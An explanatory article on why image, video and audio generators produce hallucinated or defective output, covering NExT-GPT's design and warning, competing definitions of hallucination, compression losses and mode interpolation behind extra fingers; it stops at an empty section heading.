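# Hallucinated and low-quality images, video and audio from generative AI, and the harm of trusting them

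## What hallucinated and low-quality output means

Multimodal generators are AI systems that produce new images, video or audio, usually from a written request (the prompt) and sometimes from a picture or recording that the user supplies. Some of their output is visibly broken, such as garbled lettering on a shop sign or a chair leg that merges into the floor. Other output looks fine but is wrong because the system has added something with no basis in the request, the supplied material or the world. Researchers call this hallucination, though they disagree about how broadly to use the word, and some also apply it to broken output.

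In *NExT-GPT*, Wu, Fei and colleagues (2024) describe a system that takes in and produces text, images, video and audio, and they warn that it may generate "low-quality or hallucinated content". They attribute this to the quantity of fine-tuning data and the quality of the base models.

### How a generator works

A generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Developers train it on examples, often pictures paired with captions, and adjust the values to reduce a measured error. The most common design for pictures is the diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image, clip or sound remains. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, compares the process to a sugar cube dissolving in tea, except that the network learns to run it in reverse.

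In training, the program takes a clean picture, picks a noise level at random and mixes in random speckle:

noisy picture = a × clean picture + b × noise, with a² + b² = 1

At low noise levels a is close to 1, and at the highest it is close to 0, so almost nothing of the picture survives. The network receives the noisy picture and the noise level and estimates the noise. The training error is the average squared difference between that estimate and the noise the program added. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the estimated noise and adds back a little fresh randomness. It repeats this about a thousand times in early versions and far fewer in later ones. The network also receives the prompt at each step, which shifts its estimates towards pictures that had similar captions in training.

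Researchers are less sure what the network learns from its examples. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a model trained to the lowest possible error would only reproduce its training pictures. They distinguish novelty, the absence of copying, from fidelity, the closeness of the output to the real range of pictures. Pure noise is novel but has no fidelity. In their experiments with small photographs, increasing the training set from 2,048 to 16,384 pictures delayed copying and raised the best fidelity the model reached before copying began. A useful model has not yet begun to copy, so it normally invents pictures that no camera took. This becomes a problem when someone needs a picture to accurately show something real.

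Many systems work on compressed pictures, because working on pixels directly is slow and takes a lot of computing power. An encoder compresses pictures into much smaller grids of numbers, the diffusion model removes noise from grids of this kind, and a decoder turns the finished grid back into pixels. Petsangourakis, Sfikas and Kakogeorgiou (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Boost Your Latents*, studied a setup that shrinks a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels from 196,608 numbers to 4,096, so the decoder has to supply a lot of fine detail. They left the diffusion model unchanged and trained a new decoder that also received a numerical summary of the picture's content. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures was up to 16% lower than with a comparable decoder without the summary, so the decoder can be partly responsible for a poor picture. *oboro* (2025), a paper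 on training an image generator with limited data, notes that compression can also cause blurry faces, unnatural hands and illegible text, because no later step can recover detail that compression has already thrown away. People often blame the noise removal for these faults.

A base decoder is the ready-made component that turns a system's internal signals into the final picture, clip or sound. It is a larger unit than the decoder inside a diffusion model. In NExT-GPT, for example, it is a complete diffusion model that other developers built. If a base decoder draws hands badly, a system built around it will tend to do so too, however well the rest of the system interprets the request.

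Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. It changes some or all of the model's adjustable values so that its output becomes more like the new examples. In *Exploring Diffusion Models' Corruption Stage in Few-Shot Fine-tuning*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion v1.5 on small sets of pictures and tracked how closely its output resembled them. The resemblance rose quickly, fell as noisy patterns spread over the images, then rose again until the model could only produce copies of the training pictures. With more training pictures, the noisy phase started later and did less damage. They suggest that a model fine-tuned on a few pictures loses its general ability to clean up stray errors. For a single training picture, they calculated that a small disturbance late in generating an image would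 grow to about 2.65 times its squared size, whereas the original model would remove it. The calculation assumes a much simplified network, but their test images showed the same pattern.

### Why a model fills gaps

A model's prior is what it has learned to expect from its training data. The model uses it to fill in what the input leaves out, which for a prompt is nearly everything. The prompt "a doctor" does not specify the doctor's sex, clothes or surroundings, but the picture has to show them, so the model fills in what usually appeared with the word in its training data.

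The same happens when the input is a picture. AI enhancement uses a generator to make an unclear picture or recording look or sound clearer. Engineers treat it as an inverse problem, in which they work back from a degraded measurement to the original. In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) write this as y = A(x*) + n, where x* is the real scene, A is the blurring or masking, n is random noise and y is what the camera recorded. Blurring discards information, so many different originals could have produced the same y.

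The methods they study alternate between moving a draft towards pictures that are likely under the prior and correcting it to agree with y. The correction can fix only the details that y constrains. Where blur has removed the detail around an eye, whatever the prior adds can remain after the correction, and in one of their deblurred faces part of a pair of glasses appeared. They then made the prior's moves more cautious and left the correction rule unchanged. When the task was to fill in a masked part of a face, human judges preferred the changed method in 91.9% of the blind comparisons that did not end in a tie. This is decent evidence that much of the invented content comes from the prior.

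### Competing definitions

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of "hallucination" in computer vision to research on enlarging small pictures, where the aim was to add realistic detail. The word now usually means a fault, and another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), applies it to text, images, video and audio. Researchers disagree about what the output must conflict with to count as hallucinated.

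*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) defines a hallucination as an output with zero or near-zero probability under the distribution behind the training data. One example is a hand with extra fingers. The researchers attribute this to mode interpolation, in which the model blends two kinds of training example into something that never occurs in the data.

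Chen and colleagues count any inconsistency with the input as a faithfulness hallucination, such as pears instead of the peaches in the prompt, or a triangular clock instead of an oval one. An inconsistency with established knowledge is a factuality hallucination, such as a laser beam that enters glass without bending. *InfiHall-Bench* (2026), a test for generators that build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise, also treats a mismatch between prompt and picture as hallucination.

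Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, object to that. They argue that a mismatch with the prompt is a failure to follow instructions, and they reserve "hallucination" for what a model adds beyond the prompt from its own bias, such as oranges in a bowl of apples, a rider on a horse, or a doctor who is always a man in a white coat. They say that checking whether the requested things are present gives only a lower bound on performance, while examining the additions gives an upper bound. They concede that some additions are "not errors per se", but their formal definition counts any unrequested object, which would include the grass under the horse. Every picture contains more than its prompt specifies, so the proposal seems better suited to measuring bias than to finding mistakes.

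*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines a hallucination as a plausible error. A hallucination is impactful if it harms the device's performance of its task and benign if it has no significant effect. The definition excludes obvious errors that users can trace to a known fault of the device.

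### A six-fingered hand and an invented face

Suppose someone asks for "a woman waving" and gets a convincing photograph in which the raised hand has six fingers. Aithal and colleagues would call this a hallucination if such hands almost never appear in the source of the training pictures. Some people do have six fingers, so the classification depends on the data. The picture is faithful to the prompt, which did not mention fingers, so under Chen and colleagues' scheme the extra finger can only be a factual error, one that contradicts common knowledge about hands. It fits Kasaei and Rohban's proposal badly because, although nobody requested the finger, a bias learned from photographs should pull towards five. For Granstedt and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the viewer would accept the hand, and most people who looked at it would not. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test of whether AI models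 understand conspicuous flaws in generated pictures, lists extra or missing fingers as a "count anomaly", a type of artifact, rather than as a hallucination.

Suppose a user gives a program a blurred frame from a security camera, and it returns a sharp face that is not the face of the man who stood there. The new face lies well inside the range of ordinary face photographs, so it is not a hallucination under the training-distribution definition. Whether it is faithful is unclear, because it might match the frame very well if blurred again. Factuality is also hard to judge, since one stranger's appearance is hardly established world knowledge. Kasaei and Rohban wrote about text prompts, but their idea applies here too, because the model has added a face from its prior. The FDA authors' definition clearly fits, since the face is plausible and wrong, and it becomes impactful once anyone uses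 it to identify a person.

Jin and colleagues define hallucination in restored pictures by comparing the result with the ground truth, meaning the real scene, scan or recording against which generated content can be checked. Their definition covers both examples. Type I hallucinations are visible artifacts that a viewer can often spot in the result alone, such as a sixth finger in a restored photograph. Type II hallucinations are plausible details that conflict with the true picture, such as the invented face. Outside the laboratory this comparison is seldom possible, because people usually enhance a picture when they don't have a sharp original.

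These disagreements affect which images a developer would filter out. Under the training-distribution definition, a developer would discard the hand, which would have fooled few people, and keep the face. Developers can apply that definition without knowing who will look at the picture or why, but for the same reason they can't use it to catch a believable mistake about a particular person. If the same face had come from the prompt "portrait of a middle-aged man", there would have been no particular man to get wrong, and inspecting the pixels would not reveal the difference between the two cases.

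### Plausibility and impact

Granstedt and colleagues classify errors by impact, the damage an error does to the task, and by plausibility, how easily it passes for correct. An obvious error can still ruin the task, and a nearly undetectable one can be trivial. Because plausibility is a matter of degree, they set a threshold and call errors above it hallucinations.

The scheme supports the argument that an AI system may lead to worse outcomes than a conventional device even if it makes fewer serious errors. Conventional devices tend to fail in predictable ways, which users learn to recognise and existing safeguards can catch. A plausible error may get past both. In an invented example, an older system makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 outputs and its users catch 95% of them, so one gets through. A newer system makes only five, but they are so convincing that users catch 40%, and three get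 through. When serious errors fall to a quarter, more of them still get through if the share that users miss more than quadruples.

The paper illustrates the point with a mock diagram and does not measure how often users catch errors. Its argument shows that a system with fewer errors can do more harm, not that AI systems generally do, and it accepts that an imperfect device can be useful. It also treats "benign" as a provisional label, since a harmless invention may become harmful if someone later bases a decision on the stored output.

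Plausibility also depends on the viewer's expertise. The FDA paper cites a 2013 Pew survey in which doctors disagreed with about a third of the diagnoses that patients had reached with the help of online sources. An error that convinces a patient may be obvious to a doctor, so under the paper's definition the same output can be a hallucination for the patient and an ordinary mistake for the doctor. Expertise does not always help, and the paper points to recent cases in which such errors fooled lawyers. It hardly helps with the invented face, because the person who would notice the error is someone who knows the man.

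From here on, hallucination means generated content that can pass as correct but has no basis in the input, the request or the facts. This definition keeps the FDA authors' emphasis on plausibility but does not depend on one viewer's training. A visible defect is a flaw, such as garbled lettering or a melted object, that an ordinary viewer can notice without a reference. By these definitions, the invented face is a hallucination and the six-fingered hand is a visible defect, even when a hurried viewer misses it. Aithal and colleagues call the hand a hallucination. The grass under the horse is neither, because there is no correct version to compare it with.

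## NExT-GPT: a language model joined to ready-made generators

NExT-GPT is a research system from the National University of Singapore that can mix text, pictures, video and sound in any combination. The paper appeared in September 2023, and the International Conference on Machine Learning published it in 2024. Wu and colleagues took a language model, an encoder and three generators that other developers had already trained, and they trained small networks to connect them. This cost far less than training everything themselves. The design also makes the two causes in their warning fairly easy to trace, because the base models and the fine-tuning data are separate parts with published sizes.

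### One request from input to output

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a harbour and types "show this place at night, with three boats to the left of the pier". The text goes straight to the language model. The photograph first goes through ImageBind, an encoder with 1.2 billion parameters (adjustable values), which converts it into lists of numbers that describe small patches of the picture.

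A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as lists of numbers. The input projection, a network with 28 million parameters, converts the patches into similar tokens. It starts with a set of "concept tokens", assigns each patch to the one it most resembles, and merges the groups in several stages. Ideally, the patches of water end up in one token and the patches of pier in another.

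The language model is Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters. It writes the text of the reply, and Wu and colleagues also gave it special signal tokens for images, sound and video. If image tokens appear in the reply, the program runs the image generator. For each of these tokens, Vicuna computes a list of numbers from the whole conversation, and these lists represent what the picture should show. In their tests, four tokens were enough for an image and eight for sound, while video needed more.

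The developers of Stable Diffusion v1.5, the image generator, trained it to work from the output of its text encoder, which turns a caption into numbers. Stable Diffusion can't use Vicuna's numbers directly, so an output projection with 31 million parameters converts the signal tokens into the text encoder's format. The converted numbers then guide Stable Diffusion as it generates the picture. NExT-GPT uses ZeroScope for video and AudioLDM for sound, each with its own output projection.

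On this route Stable Diffusion never receives the photograph, only the details of the harbour that remain after passing through the concept tokens, Vicuna and a few image tokens.

### What the developers trained

The system has about 12.4 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues trained 155 million of them, or 1.2%, which they round to 1%. The input projection accounts for 28 million and the three output projections for 94 million. The other 33 million are from LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original values fixed and adds small trainable matrices. They did not train ImageBind or any of the three generators.

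Training had three stages. The first stage changed only the input projection. Vicuna wrote captions for images, video clips and sounds, and the errors in those captions were used to adjust the projection. The examples came from over 3 million captioned images, a large set of stock video and about 46,000 captioned sounds.

The second stage trained the output projections on the same collections, this time with the captions as input. The training error had three parts:

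total error = signal-token error + distance from the caption's numbers + denoising error

The signal-token error is high when the model fails to produce the right tokens after a caption. The distance term compares the numbers representing the tokens with those the generator's text encoder produces for the caption. The denoising error is the generator's usual training error, measured with the projected numbers as its input. The generator doesn't change, but the program can still calculate how changing the projection would affect the denoising error.

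In the third stage, instruction tuning, the researchers trained LoRA and the projections together on example conversations. Most existing instruction datasets had only text answers, so they made two of their own. One has 15,000 single exchanges, 5,000 each for images, video and sound, with requests that GPT-4 wrote from existing captions. The other, for modality-switching instruction tuning (MosIT), has 5,000 dialogues of three to seven turns that switch between media. The team wrote template dialogues, and GPT-4 produced more on over 100 topics. The team then found matching pictures, clips and sounds on sites such as YouTube or generated them with tools such as Midjourney, and people filtered the results.

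Five thousand dialogues are few for a system meant to accept and produce any combination of four media. There are 15 possible combinations of input and 15 of output, which makes 225 pairings. The dialogues average 4.8 turns, so they contain about 24,000 turns in total. If these were spread evenly over the pairings and 100 topics, each pairing would have roughly one turn per topic. Real dialogues are much less evenly spread, so many pairings probably have no example at all.

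### Where errors enter

The frozen generator limits what the system can draw. *NExT-OMNI* (Luo, Xia and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a later system from an overlapping group, reports scores for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions appear in a picture. The model scored 0.97 out of 1 for a single object, 0.35 for counting and 0.04 for position. The request for three boats to the left of the pier needs both counting and position, so it would probably fail even if every earlier component worked. Wu and colleagues describe errors in number and spatial relations as inherent to Stable Diffusion, and list the diffusion model's capabilities among the limits on their own system.

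The NExT-GPT paper also argues that signal tokens can help, since a written caption may lose visual information that a list of numbers can carry. To test this, five volunteers compared four systems on 100 complicated requests written by GPT-4. NExT-GPT did better than two systems that pass text between separate tools, and better than a version of itself that sent a written caption to the generator. The last comparison is the most useful because only the link between the language model and the generator changed. But the test is small, and the training pulls the signal tokens towards the numbers for a caption, which probably limits how much more information than a caption they can carry.

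Errors in the projections are harder to see. If the input projection represents a white cane as an umbrella, Vicuna will write about an umbrella, and Stable Diffusion may draw a hallucinated umbrella with no visible defects.

Wu and colleagues tested the input side by replacing the grouping method with a single linear layer, the simplest kind of projection. The score fell from 66.7 to 63.8 on a standard set of questions about pictures, and from 61.4 to 57.1 on one set of questions about video. So the projection has a moderate effect on how much of the input reaches the language model. Even the full system scored only 48.4 on VizWiz, a set of visual questions from blind people, who often can't check the answer themselves. Some of those errors must come from the encoder or from Vicuna.

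The shortage of fine-tuning data is the least well tested of these explanations. The paper's experiments vary the projection and the number of signal tokens, but not the amount of instruction data. A system with no example of a certain request could plausibly fall back on its prior and produce something more common. However, Vicuna and Stable Diffusion had much larger training sets, so an unusual subject need not be a problem if the system can already connect the two models. The researchers say they want to increase the amount of instruction data significantly. They also suggest that extra signal tokens might improve the results with more data and a stronger diffusion model.

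### What compression removes

Stable Diffusion also loses detail because it works on compressed pictures. A 512 by 512 pixel colour picture contains 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values. Its autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together) shrinks this to a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values. This 48-fold reduction matches the one in the smaller setup that Petsangourakis and colleagues studied.

Each cell of the grid stands for a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A face 40 pixels wide and 40 high has 4,800 colour values in the original and about 100 values in the grid, which have to describe the eyes, mouth, skin and lighting. A small letter may fit inside a single cell, with four values for its shape, its colour and whatever is next to it. The ratio is only a rough guide to how much detail is lost, because the encoder also uses information from neighbouring blocks and its values are more precise than ordinary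 pixel values. A clear sky loses little because neighbouring pixels are nearly the same, but small print is easily garbled because moving one stroke by a pixel or two can turn one letter into another.

In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of loss by compressing and rebuilding real pictures, without generating anything new, and then running text-recognition software on the results. The test has 6,000 pictures with 76,126 pieces of text, all of which the software could read correctly in the originals. A word counted as preserved only if every letter matched, including capitals. The researchers also used a face-recognition model to compare 17,700 rebuilt faces with the originals. Small text and small faces suffered most, and standard measures of picture quality often failed to reflect the damage because they average over the whole image.

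Wu, Luo and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they describe this loss as an upper bound on the quality of generated pictures. A generator can produce grids that the encoder would never produce from a real photograph, and some of them may decode into clearer letters. It also doesn't have to reproduce a particular face unless the user asks for one. The test is still good evidence that a generator built on a poor autoencoder will have trouble with small detail, however well it follows the prompt.

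### Results by task

The table gives some of NExT-GPT's results. FID and FD measure the distance between a set of generated examples and a set of real ones, and MCD measures the difference between two recordings of speech, so lower is better for all three. The video editing score measures how well the edited video matches the text, so higher is better.

| Task | Measure | NExT-GPT | Best competing result in the paper |
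|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from text | FID | 11.18 | 11.21 (Stable Diffusion) |
| Sound from text | FD | 23.25 | 22.90 (CoDi) |
| Video from text | FID | 12.69 | 13.17 (MakeVideo) |
| Speech editing | MCD | 0.300 | 0.349 (AudioLDM) |
| Video editing | Match with text | 0.268 | 0.289 (Pix2Video) |
| Image editing, object | FID | 6.62 | 3.78 (DiffEdit) |
| Image editing, background | FID | 14.27 | 1.74 (DiffEdit) |

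For pictures, the system scores almost the same as Stable Diffusion alone. The same is true for sound, where AudioLDM alone scores 23.31. One would expect this if the frozen generator sets the quality. However, the paper also reports a better FID of 10.07 for NExT-GPT. FID compares whole sets of pictures, so a better choice of what to draw can lower it even if the generator draws no better. It is also a poor measure of whether any one picture matches its request.

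Image editing is NExT-GPT's weakest task. Wu and colleagues compared it with four specialised methods on four measures, and it came fourth out of five on all of them. The gap is largest for the background, which an edit should usually leave unchanged. The pipeline may be the reason. If the original image reaches the generator only as a few signal tokens, the generator has to generate a new background, which will differ from the original. A person who asks for a small change could then get a picture with many other changes.

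Human evaluators also scored the system on complicated requests that mixed several media. They rated its images higher than its video and sound, and combinations of media slightly lower than a single medium.

NExT-GPT does considerably worse than later models on OpenING, a test in which a system has to produce text and pictures over several turns. The MosIT dialogues were meant to teach it to handle long exchanges with changing media like these. Luo and colleagues report that NExT-GPT averaged 23.5, the lowest of 12 systems, while their own system averaged 55.0. They had an obvious interest in their system doing well, but the other systems also did better than NExT-GPT, most of them by a wide margin.

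### The warning and its reuse

The warning about the quantity of fine-tuning data and the quality of the base models is in the impact statement at the end of the NExT-GPT paper. Wu and colleagues add that the faulty content could be harmful. They ask users to interpret results carefully and follow the licensing rules, and they prohibit commercial use. The statement includes no error rate, list of riskier tasks or advice on checking results.

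*MODA* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2025), from a different team at Nankai University and the technology company Kuaishou, contains a nearly identical warning. It covers the same points in the same order: fine-tuning data and base models, "low-quality or hallucinated content", possible harm, careful interpretation, licensing and the ban on commercial use. It differs mainly in mentioning the fine-tuning data in general, not just its quantity, and in saying the problem affects most multimodal language models.

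But MODA does not appear to generate images. It joins an image encoder to a language model, and its researchers tested it on 21 benchmarks where it answers in text. The tasks include reading charts, playing a character and recognising emotions. For MODA, "hallucinated content" therefore has to mean false statements about a picture, such as a wrong account of how someone in it feels. For NExT-GPT, it can also mean a sound that nobody asked for or an invented object in a generated picture. A reader could not learn this difference from the two warnings alone.

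Both teams had enough information to give more specific warnings. Before special training on emotion tasks, the smaller version of MODA was right 58.5% of the time on a test of whether a post is sarcastic, where guessing would be right about half the time. With that training it reached 88.5%. Telling users not to rely on the general version to detect sarcasm would have been much more useful than advising them to be careful. Wu and colleagues could similarly have warned that image editing may change the background.

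Such a warning is a weak claim about the output, because one bad picture is enough to confirm that errors may occur and no number of good ones would contradict it. It also leaves checking to users, who often have nothing to check against. (A later section covers whether such warnings change what people do.) The explanation of the causes is a stronger claim. If the quantity of data and the quality of the base models limit the system, then more data and better base models should improve it. Neither paper tests this by changing one while holding the other constant.

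NExT-GPT's stated limitation, its reliance on frozen base models, is also its main selling point. Wu and colleagues present using existing models and training only 1% of the parameters as key advantages, because this keeps costs low and makes it easy to add new media. They chose this design knowing its drawback, which seems reasonable for a research prototype, especially one with a ban on commercial use. The choice would be harder to defend in a product that people used to make decisions.

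### What later designs changed

NExT-OMNI, which Luo and colleagues released in October 2025, replaces the large, separate diffusion models at the end with small output networks that have about 128 million parameters in total. The team started from existing encoders and a 7-billion-parameter language model, but trained them further instead of leaving them frozen.

The system turns a picture into a grid of entries from a codebook, a list of patterns learned by the encoder. It produces a new picture using a method called discrete flow matching, which starts with a completely corrupted grid. At each step, the model estimates the correct entry for every position at once, and the program moves some entries closer to those estimates. Part of the training error measures how well the system rebuilds the original picture or sound, so that it keeps the detail as well as the general meaning. In a smaller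 experiment, adding this part raised the GenEval score from 59.4 to 62.6 out of 100.

The full system scored 0.85 on GenEval, against 0.43 for Stable Diffusion v1.5. The counting score rose from 0.35 to 0.79 and the position score from 0.04 to 0.78, though roughly one counting request in five still fails. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from training everything together. Chameleon, another model that handles text and pictures jointly, scored only 0.39, while SANA-1.5, a newer diffusion model that only makes pictures, scored 0.81. Putting a better generator into NExT-GPT's design might have produced much of the same improvement.

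The last training stage alone also used far more data, about 18 million examples, including 5.8 million for making or changing pictures, compared with the 20,000 examples that Wu and colleagues created. When Luo and colleagues increased the training of their 7-billion-parameter model from 500 to 2,000 steps, its GenEval score rose from 28.5 to 62.6 and its video score from 20.1 to 34.6. This is better evidence for the data explanation than anything in the NExT-GPT paper, but more steps also mean more computing time, and the test doesn't separate the effect of data from that of computing time.

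NExT-OMNI still depends on other image generators for some of its training data. Its team made about 5 million training pictures with FLUX, using only four noise-removal steps for each to save time, and also used a collection of Midjourney images. If FLUX tends to draw something wrongly, NExT-OMNI can learn the mistake. Such errors are now harder to trace because they are spread through the training data.

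The risk section also differs. Luo and colleagues discuss deliberate misuse for misinformation or manipulation, and they recommend watermarks and prompt filtering. They leave out the sentence about low-quality or hallucinated content, although the system still makes mistakes.

Training the language model along with everything else can weaken some of its abilities. In *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared language models with versions that other developers had trained to handle pictures, video or sound. The image-and-video version of Qwen2-7B, an open language model, scored higher than the original on general knowledge (40.0, up from 35.1) but lower on following instructions (48.6, down from 58.2) and mathematics (49.8, down from 60.0). With a model ten times larger, the mathematics score fell less, but the instruction score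 still fell from 81.4 to 62.9. Safety results varied, and two of the three 7-billion-parameter versions complied with harmful requests about twice as often as the original.

These models answer in text, so the study doesn't measure the effect on pictures. But a generator can only draw what the language model passes on, and a model that is worse at following instructions seems more likely to leave out the third boat. This risk is the best argument for NExT-GPT's frozen design. Zhu and colleagues describe its language model as frozen, while *A Comprehensive Review of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) includes the LoRA update in its description. Both are partly right, since LoRA changes the model's output without changing its original weights.

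Zhu and colleagues also tried averaging the parameters of several specialised versions with those of the original language model. The merged model lost an average of 2.6% on four language tests, compared with 6.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni, a model trained on several media together, though the two started from different models. The merged model was slightly worse at pictures and video than the best specialised version. Further training generally improved its understanding of pictures, but its scores on general knowledge tended to fall after about 1,000 steps.

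In another of their comparisons, LLaVA-Next, which specialises in questions about images, used 1.3 million training examples and scored 81.8 on the standard test, while NExT-GPT used 4.5 million and scored 66.7. Both start from the same kind of language model. The number of examples can't explain that result, so their quality, the task and the way the developers trained the model must matter as well.

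### The two causes in 2026

Both causes still limit openly published systems, though less severely and in a different form. The clearest recent evidence on base components comes from *InsightTok* (Yue, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of tokenizers, which compress a picture into codebook entries and rebuild it from them. The paper's own tokenizer represents a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 1,024 entries, each from a codebook of 16,384. The entries take up 14,336 bits, about 1/440 of the original picture's size.

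On the TokBench test, Chameleon's tokenizer preserved 11.6% of words, the more recent Emu3.5's preserved 41.5%, and the new tokenizer preserved 53.1%. For the smallest text, the new tokenizer preserved only 16.4%, so about five words in six were wrong even though the images were only encoded and decoded, not generated. Its score for faces was 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.28 for Chameleon's.

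Yue and colleagues got this improvement without storing more. An older tokenizer with the same number of entries and codebook size preserved only 15.0% of words. They first trained theirs in the usual way, which averages errors over the whole picture, so a misspelt street sign hardly affects the average. They then continued training on pictures chosen for their text and faces. They cut out each word or face and added a penalty if recognition software processed the original and rebuilt versions differently. An image generator trained on the new tokenizer also produced clearer text and better faces.

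So compression is only part of why small text fails. The tokenizer had room for more of the words, but its usual training did little to make it keep them. The two causes in the NExT-GPT warning overlap here, because a base model's weakness can come from the examples and the measure of error used in its own training. Luo and colleagues found that storing more detail, by using more codebook entries for each position, improved rebuilt pictures but made new ones worse, because the model had more to predict.

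More data has not removed the problem either. Yue and colleagues used about 150 million images, some of them synthetic, to build their generator, but it still depends on a tokenizer that loses almost half the words in the test. These results are for research models with published details, and the best closed commercial generators may do considerably better.

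## Hands with extra fingers: how image generators invent

Aithal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University attribute extra fingers to mode interpolation, the blending of two kinds of training example. Compression can blur a hand, but it doesn't explain a sharp one with six fingers. In 2024 the researchers tested their idea on simple problems with known answers, and then on photographs of hands.

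### The score function

A diffusion model removes noise by moving a draft towards more probable pictures. The score function gives the direction and strength of that move. For a single number x with probability density p(x), it is the slope of the logarithm of the density:

s(x) = d/dx log p(x)

A picture has many values, and the score has one slope for each. The network doesn't need to learn the score separately, because the score equals the negative of the estimated noise divided by b, the share of noise in the noisy picture.

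For one bell-shaped peak with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score is (μ − x)/σ². It points towards the peak from both sides. If there are two peaks, it points towards the nearer one, so it changes direction somewhere between them. With peaks at 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the score is (1 − 1.5)/0.0025 = −200 just to the left of 1.5 and +200 just to the right. Most of that change happens within about a hundredth of a unit.

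Neural networks are poor at learning such sudden jumps and tend to smooth them out. Training probably does little to correct this, because it minimizes the average error and hardly any examples fall in the gap when there is little noise. In the smoothed version, the pull near 1.5 is far too weak, so a sample that is there late in the process may never reach either peak. Aithal and colleagues found the mismatch mainly in the last 20 of 1,000 steps. In earlier steps, heavier noise widens the peaks and smooths the true score, so the network can learn it more accurately.

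### Three narrow peaks

Their first dataset consisted of single numbers drawn from three equally likely peaks at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers. At 1.5, ten standard deviations from the peaks at 1 and 2, the density from each of those peaks is about 2 × 10⁻²² of its maximum, so real data would almost never contain such a number. Yet some of the 100 million numbers the model generated fell between the peaks, less often the further they were from a peak.

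Such samples are rare. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) reports about 52 in a million in a similar test with peaks half a unit apart.

Aithal and colleagues found that blends became less common with more training data and with more noise-removal steps. When they moved the third peak from 3 to 4, farther from the second, far fewer samples fell between the two. They also tried 25 peaks in a square grid, where blends appeared only between nearest neighbours. After they rotated the grid into a diamond, the model produced no horizontal blends, because the closest peaks no longer lay in that direction.

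The researchers had chosen the distribution themselves, so they could calculate its true score. When they used this in place of the network's estimate, the blends disappeared. This is the paper's best evidence because it traces the fault to the learned score rather than the step-by-step procedure. It doesn't show that the problem with the learned score was its smoothness.

Bhosale and colleagues tested that more directly. They added a penalty on large network weights, which forces a network to learn a smoother function, and the model produced more samples outside the peaks. Reducing the training data also made the score smoother and increased the errors. They then proved a lower limit on the model's density at a distance δ from the real data:

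p(x) ≥ C × exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

Here C is the lowest density at the edge of the real data, S is the greatest strength of the score, and L is the fastest rate at which the score changes. A smoother score has a smaller L, which raises the limit. The proof shows that some impossible output is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that such output is common, because the limit can be tiny.

### Extra squares and extra fingers

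The next dataset had small black-and-white pictures divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no picture had two of the same shape. About 5% of the pictures the model generated had a repeated shape, including some with two squares.

Simply averaging two pictures would give two faint squares rather than two complete ones, so Aithal and colleagues argue that the blending happens in the network's internal representation. They plotted the values from its narrowest layer and found that the pictures with two squares fell between those with a square near the top and those with a square near the bottom. The plot reduces many dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so this is suggestive evidence at most.

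For the last test, the researchers trained a model on 5,000 photographs from a collection showing the hands of 190 people against a white background. It generated clear pictures of hands, but some had missing fingers and others had six, seven or eight. The researchers compare these hands to the extra squares, but they don't identify which two kinds of hand the model blended. The result is therefore consistent with mode interpolation but doesn't demonstrate it.

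### Detecting a faulty picture as it forms

If a sample is stuck where the score is unreliable, the model's estimates should keep changing. At each step, the program can calculate the finished picture that the current noise estimate implies:

predicted picture = (noisy picture − b × estimated noise) / a

For good samples this prediction soon settles, while for faulty ones it tends to keep moving. Aithal and colleagues measure the movement as a variance over a chosen range of steps, from T₁ to T₂:

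Hal = (1 / |T₂ − T₁|) × Σ (prediction at step t − average prediction)²

They then discard samples with a high value.

| Dataset | Faulty samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three peaks | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 peaks | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The hands result comes from 40 faulty and 88 good pictures that the researchers labelled manually. The filter would reduce the share of faulty pictures from 31% to about 10%, but would also discard about 17 good ones. Such a filter is useful when faults are common. If only 52 in a million samples were faulty, even a filter that kept 98% of good samples would discard about 20,000 good ones to remove about 50 bad ones.

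The measure also depends on the range of steps. The researchers used the last 15 steps for the three peaks, but for the shapes they used steps 850 to 700 of a countdown from 1,000, which is quite early. They acknowledge that the choice is crucial. Someone with a new model would probably need a set of known faults to choose the range.

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, repeated the hands test with 128 generated pictures and independent human judges. The variance measure also worked well on their different model, though they had chosen the range of steps that suited it best. Local intrinsic dimension worked better. It is roughly the number of independent ways in which the model could slightly vary a picture, and they argue that a faulty hand has too many of these, for example because its number of fingers can vary.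 Steering generation towards lower values reduced the share of faulty hands from 29.3% to 9.0%.

### Training on generated images

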